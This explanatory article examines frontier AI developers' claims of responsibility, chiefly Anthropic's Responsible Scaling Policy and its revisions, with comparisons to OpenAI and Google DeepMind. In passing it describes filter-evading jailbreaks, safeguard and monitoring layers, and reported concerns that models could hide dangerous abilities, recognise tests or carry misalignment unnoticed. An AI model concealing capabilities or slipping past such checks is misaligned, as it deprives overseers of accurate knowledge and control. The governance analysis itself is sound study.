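# Radical responsibility: how frontier AI developers' claim to answer for their technology shapes releases and governance

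## What does it mean for an AI developer to take radical responsibility for its technology?

"Radical responsibility" is a phrase that Daniela Amodei, president and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used in 2026 to explain what AI safety means to her company. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then hold conversations, write software and work through long tasks on a computer. Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) are frontier developers, companies that train some of the most capable models of the day. All three have claimed from early on that building this technology gives them special duties. How much such a claim commits a company to depends on what it means by "responsibility", a word with several meanings that are easily confused.

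### Amodei's definition

In the spring of 2026, Daniela Amodei spoke to business students at Stanford University, and her student interviewer, Gintare Zukauskaite, asked what she meant by AI safety. Amodei replied that the term had become a little overloaded because people use it in so many contexts. At the highest level, she said, it meant "taking a form of radical responsibility for the technology that we're developing." This wording comes from an automated transcript that McDowell (2026) published for the Stanford Graduate School of Business in June. *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026), an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Daily, had quoted the same phrase in May, so the wording does not depend on the automated transcript alone.

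Amodei explained the phrase by comparing AI developers with social media companies. She said the founders of those companies never set out to cause eating disorders among teenage girls, but chose metrics, wanted rapid growth and built towards it. She asked her audience to imagine going back to the start of Facebook or Twitter, thinking through all the ways the product could go wrong, and trying to prevent some of them. She granted that the comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had seen products spread on that scale before, while AI developers can learn from other people's mistakes.

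The comparison makes responsibility mostly a matter of foresight, which is open to an objection. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that internal Facebook research, leaked by former employee Frances Haugen, had linked Instagram to worse body image among some teenage girls. Facebook disputed the newspaper's reading of the research. If the newspaper was right, the company by then had evidence of harm and commercial reasons to carry on, so lack of foresight was no longer the problem. A developer that learns only to anticipate harms can still fail to act on a warning when doing so would hurt its business.

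Amodei's list of harms began with chemical and biological weapons and with cyber warfare, the reason Anthropic had just kept its Mythos model from general release. (*"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, later put that delay at four months.) She went on to user wellness, child safety, misinformation and election integrity, and credited the safety teams of older technology companies with much of the groundwork. These harms call for different kinds of work, because a company can find everyday harm to users in its own usage records and correct its product as it goes, but it has to act on mass-casualty weapons before the first case occurs.

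Zukauskaite also asked how a safety company copes with having to earn money. Amodei answered that the two aims conflict less than people expect, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which do not want a model that invents facts or produces harmful output. She said safety and commerce had been entirely aligned until quite recently, but models now improve so fast that there is a tension over timing. Customers want the new model at once, while the company wants longer to understand the risks. Anthropic has long held that the two aims are compatible. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account of the company's legal design from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, attributes this belief to the founders, along with the stronger belief that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales.

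Her claim holds best for harms that fall on the customer. A bank that buys access to Claude suffers when the model gets a figure wrong, and will pay for a more reliable one. The same bank loses little if a stranger uses the model to attack a water utility. Dario Amodei drew this distinction in *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile of the company for TIME. He singled out decisions that affect people outside a transaction who never consented to it, and argued that Anthropic's structure lets it do right by them. He also likened the AI industry to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off when everyone does. On that view, the market rewards companies for taking risks and punishes restraint. This is hard to reconcile with his sister's account, unless she is describing sales to cautious businesses and he is describing the race among developers.

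### Three senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several quite different meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* applies his list to computing. A lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers (role), a storm for a fallen tree (causal), a reckless driver for the repair bill (liability), and a sane adult for her own conduct (capacity). People arguing about AI companies mostly use three senses, which only partly overlap with Hart's.

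One sense of responsibility is a duty to prevent future harm, which concerns what a developer ought to do now, given what might happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this forward-looking sense from the backward-looking one, in which people ask after an accident who was at fault and whom to punish.

Accountability, the second sense, needs at least two parties. In 2007 the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum could be a parliament, a regulator, a court or a board of directors. A relationship that lacks any of these elements falls short of accountability. A company that publishes a long report on its own safety work has explained itself,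 but if no reader can require answers to questions or act on a bad answer, the report is closer to publicity, though it may be very informative.

The third is legal liability, which determines who pays for damage after it happens, and how much. Courts impose it under rules that vary by country, but they usually ask whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, and whether the breach caused the loss.

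The three can differ widely. Suppose a company trains a model that is good at finding software flaws. Before release, its staff worry about criminals, so they test the model and add filters that block requests for help with an attack. An attacker splits the job into harmless-looking questions, gets past the filters and shuts down a hospital's computers for a week.

The company took its duty to prevent harm seriously, and it may now tighten the filters. But it is accountable only if someone outside can demand the test results, judge whether the tests were good enough, and impose a penalty if they were not. Nobody can do that if the company alone decides what to publish. The hospital, meanwhile, wants its money back. The company may reply that its terms of use forbid attacks, that the criminal is the one who broke the law, and that no filter is perfect, and still sincerely believe that it is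 responsible for the technology. Conversely, a legislature can make a company pay for damage however careful it was, and the company may pay without ever having felt a duty to anyone.

Amodei's definition is forward-looking. A developer tries to foresee and prevent harm, and the definition does not include anyone else checking the developer's work. Elsewhere in the talk, she told one student that people should hold companies accountable for how carefully they use personal data. Asked about regulation, she said that sensible rules will have to play a part, because developers see how people abuse the technology while regulators know how to build a system that others can follow and enforce. She does not reject accountability, but treats it as a separate matter that depends on governments and the public. She does not discuss liability for damage. Perrigo noted in 2024 that it was unclear whether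 the public could sue Anthropic's directors for failing to put safety first.

The forward-looking duty arguably should come first. Liability makes the wrongdoer pay, but no company could pay for a pandemic that its model had helped someone start. A forum that judges conduct after the event would also come too late. If the worst harms on Amodei's list are real possibilities, somebody has to think about them beforehand, and the developer has the model months before anyone else does. But without a forum, the company sets its own standard and decides whether it has met it.

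### Responsible innovation

Scholars of science policy had worked on this demand well before AI companies took it up. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) set out four requirements for responsible research and development: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. They developed the framework partly through work with SPICE, one of the first large research projects in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. SPICE studied whether particles sprayed into the stratosphere could cool the Earth, and its engineers wanted to test some of the equipment by flying a balloon with a hose attached, about a kilometre up. The British research council funding the project required a review by an independent panel before the flight could go ahead. The panel asked for more work, including on public engagement, and the researchers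 eventually cancelled the flight.

Anticipation means asking "what if" early and methodically, while the design is still easy to change. This is the core of what Amodei described, and she practiced it when she imagined going back to the founding of Facebook.

Reflexivity, which is harder, requires innovators to examine their own assumptions and interests and to accept that other people may see the problem itself differently. Amodei's definition doesn't include this, although her company has practised some of it elsewhere. In the essay *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic conceded that its whole picture of rapid progress might be wrong and that its work on AI development might have biased it. The belief that safety and revenue seldom conflict deserves the same scrutiny, because a company that depends on selling models has a strong incentive to accept it.

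Inclusion means involving the public and the people a technology will affect early enough for them to change the result. At Stanford, Amodei described a study in which Anthropic asked 81,000 people about their use of AI, and she called for a wide discussion among governments, universities and civil society about work and the kind of society people want. *Making AI systems you can rely on*, on Anthropic's website, counts anyone affected by the company's technology or actions as a "user". Surveys on this scale give a developer good information about people's hopes and worries, but they give those people no say over what it builds or when it releases it. The definition of radical responsibility does not promise them a say either, because it leaves both the imagining and the preventing to the company.

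The last part, responsiveness, is the ability to change course as knowledge, circumstances or public values change. Amodei's definition implies some of this, because nobody can prevent a harm without being ready to alter a plan. Anthropic's decision on Mythos is a real example, and it disappointed customers who wanted the model. But Anthropic acted on its own assessment of the danger, whereas the balloon team had to satisfy a panel it did not control. Responsiveness in the 2013 framework also includes responding to public values, which may differ from a developer's view of the risk because people may object to a technology even when it works as its makers intended.

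### What the companies said of themselves at the start

DeepMind came first. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 and attached safety conditions to its sale to Google in January 2014. Press reports at the time described an ethics board that would oversee the use of the technology, and the founders later said there was a bar on military use. In Bovens's terms, they had promised to be careful and had also asked for a forum, a body that would judge their conduct. However, Google never published the board's membership, so outsiders could not tell who, if anyone, was judging the company.

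OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as its co-chairs. Its founders said they would advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, and argued that they could do this better without having to produce a financial return. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. (A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put someone else's interests before their own.) It also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter is broader than anything DeepMind's founders are known to have asked for, and vaguer about who may enforce it. No body acts for all of humanity and can demand an explanation from a company. The nearest things to such a forum were OpenAI's own non-profit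 board and, above it, the state officials who supervise charities.

By late 2020, a group inside OpenAI no longer trusted its leaders with these promises. Dario Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned and founded Anthropic in early 2021, and seven more staff joined them soon after. In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he recalled that OpenAI had started out claiming it would build the technology in the right way, but he and his co-founders did not feel that its leadership was taking this seriously. Daniela Amodei gave a milder account at Stanford, saying the group was running towards something rather than away from something. Perrigo reported a sharper account from a person who had spoken to Dario Amodei at the time, according to which he distrusted both Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. None of this evidence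 is neutral, since the Amodeis lead a competitor that gains from the contrast and the report of distrust rests on one unnamed source.

Anthropic's launch statement of May 2021 differed in tone from the Stanford talk. In it, the new company announced $124 million of investment and promised research towards AI systems that are reliable, steerable and interpretable (people can understand how they work), but did not use the words "responsible" or "responsibility" (Anthropic, 2021). Its 2021 certificate of incorporation, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), came closer. In it, Anthropic undertook to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. (Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained copies from the State of Delaware and shared them online.) Later versions kept the word "responsibly" but replaced the list of improvements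 with humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic had to state this specific purpose because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh such a purpose against the interests of shareholders. The clause does not explain what developing AI responsibly would involve.

*Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic's fullest early statement of its reasons, is mainly an argument about research. Anthropic wrote that AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions had, perhaps starting within a decade, and that nobody could be confident it would go well. It argued that large models behave differently from small ones, so safety researchers need to study large models, which requires an organisation that can afford to build them. The essay also discusses how to handle the resulting trade-offs responsibly, including a plan to make public commitments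 that outsiders could check.

Nobody has shown that a founding document of 2021 contains the phrase "radical responsibility". Amodei, a founder, used it to describe the company five years later, when Anthropic had a leading product and much more to answer for. The language of responsibility has meanwhile become more prominent in the company's public statements. Anthropic's website calls shaping the future of AI "a responsibility and a privilege". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned sale of shares to the public, tells investors on its first page that the company's corporate form is consistent with its commitment to AI "safety and responsibility". This shift does not make the phrase insincere, since the 2021 certificate already used the word "responsibly", but no one can treat Amodei's definition as a promise on which Anthropic was founded.

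### Why the makers cannot fully predict a frontier model

A definition of responsibility based on foresight is hard to apply to frontier models because nobody writes their abilities down as rules. A frontier model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers choose the network's design and training data, and an automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Further training shapes how it answers questions and carries out tasks. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who studies how such networks work internally, told Perrigo that developers grow these systems rather than create them directly, which is why even their makers don't understand them. In May 2024 Anthropic announced that it had found millions of "features" inside a version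 of Claude, patterns of activity that stand for particular concepts, and that switching them on or off changed the model's behaviour. This was a large advance, but it left researchers far from being able to identify everything a model can do.

One thing about the process is predictable. In 2019 and 2020 researchers at OpenAI, several of whom went on to found Anthropic, measured how models improve as training grows. They found that the average error in predicting text, L, falls smoothly with the amount of computation, C, roughly as

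L ≈ (k / C)^α

where k is a constant and the exponent α is about 0.05. Ten times the computation multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of some 11 per cent. These regularities are known as scaling laws. Models cost between $1,000 and $10,000 to train when the group began measuring them, Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, and its members forecast that the trend would hold for models costing a billion dollars or more.

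However, the formula describes average error over all kinds of text and does not predict any particular ability. When average error falls modestly, a model can go from almost never solving a certain kind of problem to solving it quite often, whether the problem is a school exam or finding a way into a bank's network. So a developer can know months ahead that its next model will be better overall without knowing which new abilities it will have.

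Testing can reduce uncertainty about what a model can do, but cannot remove it. Engineers can prove mathematically that some ordinary computer programs will never have a given fault. Dario Amodei said at the Council that no such guarantee exists for a model's abilities, and that its makers do not truly know them until a million people are using it. He compared testing a model to certifying that a person is incapable of a certain kind of bad behaviour. Perrigo also reported a concern that testers, who mostly converse with a model and look at its answers, would miss a dangerous ability if a future system concealed it.

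Even if a developer knew what its model could do, it would not know how people would use it. Dario Amodei gave the example of a user who says they are taking a virology class at Stanford and asks how to make a particular plasmid, a small ring of DNA. A real student and a would-be attacker could send the same message, so refusing all such requests would fail real students and answering them all would help attackers. Anthropic partly addresses this by monitoring how people use each model after release, hoping to see early signs in "model five" of a misuse it fears from "model six".

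A frontier AI developer has more to predict than a social media company did. Facebook's engineers wrote their product's functions themselves, so a founder who wanted to think ahead would have had to predict only how people would behave with it. A frontier developer also has to predict what its technology will be able to do. It can learn some of what it needs to know only after the technology is in wide use, when the harm it wanted to prevent may already have happened. Developers have therefore tried to settle part of this in advance by writing down which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them.

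## How do safety frameworks turn responsibility into rules?

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies had followed by early 2026. Several governments now require such documents by law. Most frameworks rest on an if-then commitment: if a model can do a particular dangerous thing, the developer must have particular protections in place.

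If a company waits until it has trained a dangerous model to decide when a release should be delayed, it has already spent money on training and has customers waiting. If it sets the rule a year earlier, it does not yet know which product the rule will delay.

### From a named harm to a decision

The developer first has to name a harm narrowly enough to test for it. "Biological weapons" is too broad, because a lone graduate and a well-funded laboratory need different kinds of help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes one threat as a person or group with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It separately lists a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that wants to develop a new type, with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

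Each threat has a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer must do more. The threshold for the graduate is a model that can significantly help such a person make or obtain the weapon and use it. The funded team's main obstacle is now getting the scarce expertise that a few hundred specialists have, so its threshold is a model that can stand in for one of them.

Developers then test the model, usually starting with quick tests such as exam-style questions, then moving on to longer tasks and to trials that compare people working with and without the model. Testers have to try as hard as a real attacker would. A model that refuses or fails at the first request may succeed after better prompting or extra training, so weak testing can make it look safer than it is.

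If the model reaches the threshold, the developer applies the matching deployment and security safeguards. Deployment safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help from the product. Security safeguards stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the parameters that make it work. A developer needs both because a thief who runs a stolen copy can remove every filter.

Someone then decides whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, make this decision together. The company then publishes its reasoning with some passages removed. This gives outsiders the explanation that Bovens's definition of accountability calls for, but the company still makes the judgement itself.

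### Claude Opus 4 and the biological weapons threshold

Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. At the time, it grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. All its earlier models had run under ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

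In one trial of Opus 4, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, though the margins of error were wide. Someone with a good plan would also still have to carry it out. Anthropic said it had not established that the model had passed the threshold, but that it could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model.

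Anthropic (2026) called this kind of result a "zone of ambiguity" when it announced version 3.0 of the policy. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it cannot argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were again ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish.

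Anthropic acted anyway because, since October 2024, its policy had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, gave two grounds for deploying a model. Either ASL-2 was enough because the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or the model had passed a threshold and the company had put ASL-3 in place and checked that nothing stronger was needed. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was far enough away, so it had to treat the model as if it had crossed a threshold. The possible harms also favour this rule, because applying ASL-3 needlessly inconveniences some biologists and costs some money, while wrongly withholding it could help someone start an epidemic.

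The protections themselves had been in preparation for some time. On its web page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) keeps a plan from October 2024 with four layers of defence against misuse:

- access controls, which let the company relax the filters for vetted users such as safety testers;
- classifiers, smaller models that score a user's request and Claude's answer as Claude writes it, and can cut the answer off;
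- slower monitoring afterwards, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model;
- a rapid response to new jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past the filters.

For security, the plan required more than one person to authorise access to the weights, and it included decoys, such as fake weight files, to expose intruders. At launch Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because weight files are very large, this limit would slow a thief enough that staff might notice the copying.

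Anthropic's use of ASL-3 safeguards is the best evidence that a framework can change what a company does. Anthropic credits the RSP with pushing it to build better classifiers, and it applied them to a flagship product although it was not certain the product needed them. But the ASL-3 safeguards were affordable, as the company itself says, so the episode does not show what it would do if the required safeguards were ruinously expensive or did not exist.

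Anthropic had also amended the standard eight days before having to meet it. Version 2.2 of the RSP, dated 14 May 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees intent on theft. The earlier version had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that works on nearly every request would make this possible more easily than a theft would. It added that few employees could carry out a theft anyway. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made the change a year before the launch instead of a week before.

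### From version 1.0 to version 2.2

The burden of proof that decided the Opus 4 case had been in place for only seven months. Version 1.0 of the RSP, from September 2023, relied more on fixed numbers and tests named in advance. It required Anthropic to repeat its evaluations every three months, set aside 1 per cent of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities, and keep a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. Version 1.0 also included a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help.

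Version 2.0, of October 2024, replaced most of this with general standards. Anthropic now had to run a full assessment after six months of improvements or a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computation spent on training with gains from more efficient methods. Anthropic said the three-month rule had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and that nobody could yet calculate the right buffer with confidence. A model that reached the self-copying level would now trigger more tests instead of stronger safeguards. The new version also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

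In March 2025, Anthropic split this research threshold in two in version 2.1 and added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups.

These changes made the policy easier to apply sensibly but harder for outsiders to check. Anyone who knows the dates can tell whether a company tested its model within three months, but judging whether the model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold requires the company's data.

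### What version 3.0 removed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0. The most disputed change was the end of its commitment to pause training. In 2023 Anthropic had written that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Later versions described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund found neither that language nor its implication of a pause in version 3.0.

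Anthropic also dropped the higher safety levels. It had never fully defined ASL-4, but the old policy required it to do so and to meet that definition. The company now considers fixed lists of future controls "overly rigid" and instead asks what argument for safety a developer should be able to make.

Anthropic also withdrew its unilateral promise of stronger security. The research organisation RAND grades the protection of model weights on five levels. Anthropic used to expect itself to reach roughly level 4, which would keep out most state-backed attackers, at the next stage. It now recommends that level to the whole industry instead. RAND considers level 5, protection against the most capable states, "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

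Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy. It also removed cyber operations, which older versions had listed only as a capability under assessment. Anthropic gave no reason, but Williams and Freund guess that it no longer thought these risks likely to reach catastrophic scale. Within months, the company was holding back its Mythos model because of its cyber warfare capabilities. The RSP had no cyber threshold, so that decision cannot have been based on one.

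### What it added

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. Beyond those protections, version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The recommendations for all developers are more ambitious, and Anthropic writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the company's public models together, along with some that only its staff use, whereas the system cards that developers already publish each describe a single new model's abilities and test results. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misalignment, the danger that a model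 pursues aims its makers did not intend, in eight claims. Two of these are that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to run through a model's behaviour unnoticed. The report lists ways these claims could fail, for instance if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and includes Claude's own review of the argument.

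A numbered argument like this gives critics specific claims to dispute. But Anthropic writes it, grades it and decides what to remove from the public copy. Outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one past the AI research threshold) and the public copy omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusion.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's public list of dated goals, on which it grades its own progress. The goals are not binding, though the company says it will try not to weaken one merely because it is going to miss it. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by January 2027, an in-house method for finding jailbreaks that is at least as good as all the outside hackers in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for getting past its filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it completed this goal on 6 October,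 after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties run between April and September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in the same month the company added a plan for a policy proposal on how fast AI research should go.

Anthropic also made promises that depend on what competitors do. If a rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so. Two other promises, both about highly capable models, do include delay. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If every company with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until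 its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

These conditions are based on the idea of marginal risk, the danger that one developer adds to what would exist anyway. Suppose five companies sell models that give an attacker the same help. If one company withdrew its model, the attacker could use another, so each company can truthfully say that its own marginal risk is near zero, even though the five together created the entire danger. A company that considers only marginal risk can therefore justify almost anything its rivals already do.

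The policy partly guards against this. Anthropic must disclose when it thinks a model poses a high risk in absolute terms. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefit to the world of continuing, and report what it has done to press for regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, must then approve the report. These requirements make the argument visible and involve more people in the decision, but they do not limit how often Anthropic may use the argument.

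### Why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its place in research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also cited the ambiguity of its tests, which weakened its case for action by others, and a political climate hostile to regulation. It concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so the change was a precaution against being trapped later.

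The other reason concerns honesty. Under the old rules, a company that declared a threshold crossed would face very expensive safeguards or even a halt, so it had a strong incentive to find otherwise. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic was struggling with such a judgement. Its policy then required an affirmative case on misalignment for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised. Version 3.0 then abolished the threshold. Anthropic had experienced the bad incentive itself, and the change also freed it from a threshold it was close to meeting.

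Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Daniela Amodei, gave his own account in the blog post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key promises if other developers did not make similar ones. He also denied that a large voluntary pause had ever been a core goal. He had hoped company policies would become a minimum for regulation if governments turned out to care about AI risk, and the best available substitute if they did not.

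The old text partly supports him. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. A footnote in version 2.0 widened this exception a great deal. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic also lobbied the US government to act.

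Many people had understood the promise differently. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader quoted an earlier description of if-then commitments, "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development", and argued that it would be odd if this had silently meant "unless others are not delaying". Even before the rewrite, the Alignment Forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had called the policy's presentation misleading, because the policy did not strictly require a pause and the post's writer did not expect Anthropic to pause in practice.

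The charge that Anthropic broke its promise is fair as a complaint about trust, even though the document always allowed for revision. Anthropic has a good defence on the wording, since using a published exception does not break a promise. But by the company's own account the exception did not yet apply, and it removed the promise instead of invoking the exception. As Williams and Freund point out, it had also done little to correct a misunderstanding that flattered it.

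Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They think the collective action problem is real and had never expected Anthropic to pause. In their view, the company could keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something in return. They prefer the third option because the second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not.

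Their worries are still substantial. A company that broke an explicit promise to pause would face public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas one that admits to high risk in a long report and carries on may face neither. Other developers may copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency. Anthropic could also easily have promised more, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals. Most important, they note, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and had to justify lowering them, which it might do if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards, which it will raise only if rivals raise theirs too or if it has a clear lead, and hardly anyone can require it to do more.

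Anthropic has changed the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified two points that readers had found unclear: it defined the AI research threshold more precisely and stated that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and was still current in mid-November, revised the AI research threshold again. It also narrowed who was guaranteed access to complete Risk Reports, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees, and required Anthropic to disclose each removal from the public copy.

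### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

OpenAI published a draft of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The comparison below uses OpenAI's April 2025 version and Google DeepMind's September 2025 version. Both companies revise these documents fairly often, so some details may have changed since.

| | Anthropic (RSP 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
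|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber attacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| What triggers action | A capability threshold for each threat | "High" ability, which worsens existing dangers, or "Critical" ability, which creates new ones | "Critical capability levels", with earlier alert thresholds as a warning |
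| Must work stop? | Only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all comparable rivals are safer | Release waits for safeguards at High; development also halts at Critical until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | Release waits until the company accepts the case for safety; so does large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust too if marginal risk is central | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can reverse the decision | Google's internal governance bodies |
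| Can a rival's conduct loosen the rules? | Yes: the stronger measures depend on rivals from the start | Yes, if OpenAI announces the change, judges that it adds little overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival | Yes: adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |

OpenAI's framework has the firmest requirement to stop, but applies it to abilities so extreme that no company had reported them when OpenAI wrote the framework. At the lower level, called High, OpenAI has acted much as Anthropic did with Opus 4. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, as having High biological ability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

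OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks both cover cyber attacks, for which Anthropic has no threshold. All three frameworks let a company weaken its rules if a rival is careless. OpenAI's exception is the tightest because it requires the company to stay more protective than its rival. Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry a year before Anthropic did, and attracted much less criticism, probably because it had never been known for a promise to pause. Each company makes the final decision itself.

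### The AI research threshold

Anthropic's most demanding plans apply to AI that speeds up AI research, because faster research could make every other danger arrive sooner. Under version 3.4 of its safety framework, one of the two ways to meet this threshold is to have a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five.

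For the second, "dramatic acceleration", Anthropic must observe or expect AI abilities overall to improve at double the normal rate. It compares this with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. Automated research, rather than more staff or computers, must plausibly account for much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress if it continues.

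"Double" has an exact meaning here. Progress in AI multiplies from year to year, so two years of it in one means squaring the annual gain. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computation triples and the efficiency of algorithms also triples, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. More generally, if the normal annual gain is b and research runs at f times the normal rate, the year's gain is

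G = b^f

and the threshold lies at f = 2. Doubling the productivity of researchers is a different thing and need not double the rate of progress, because research also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time.

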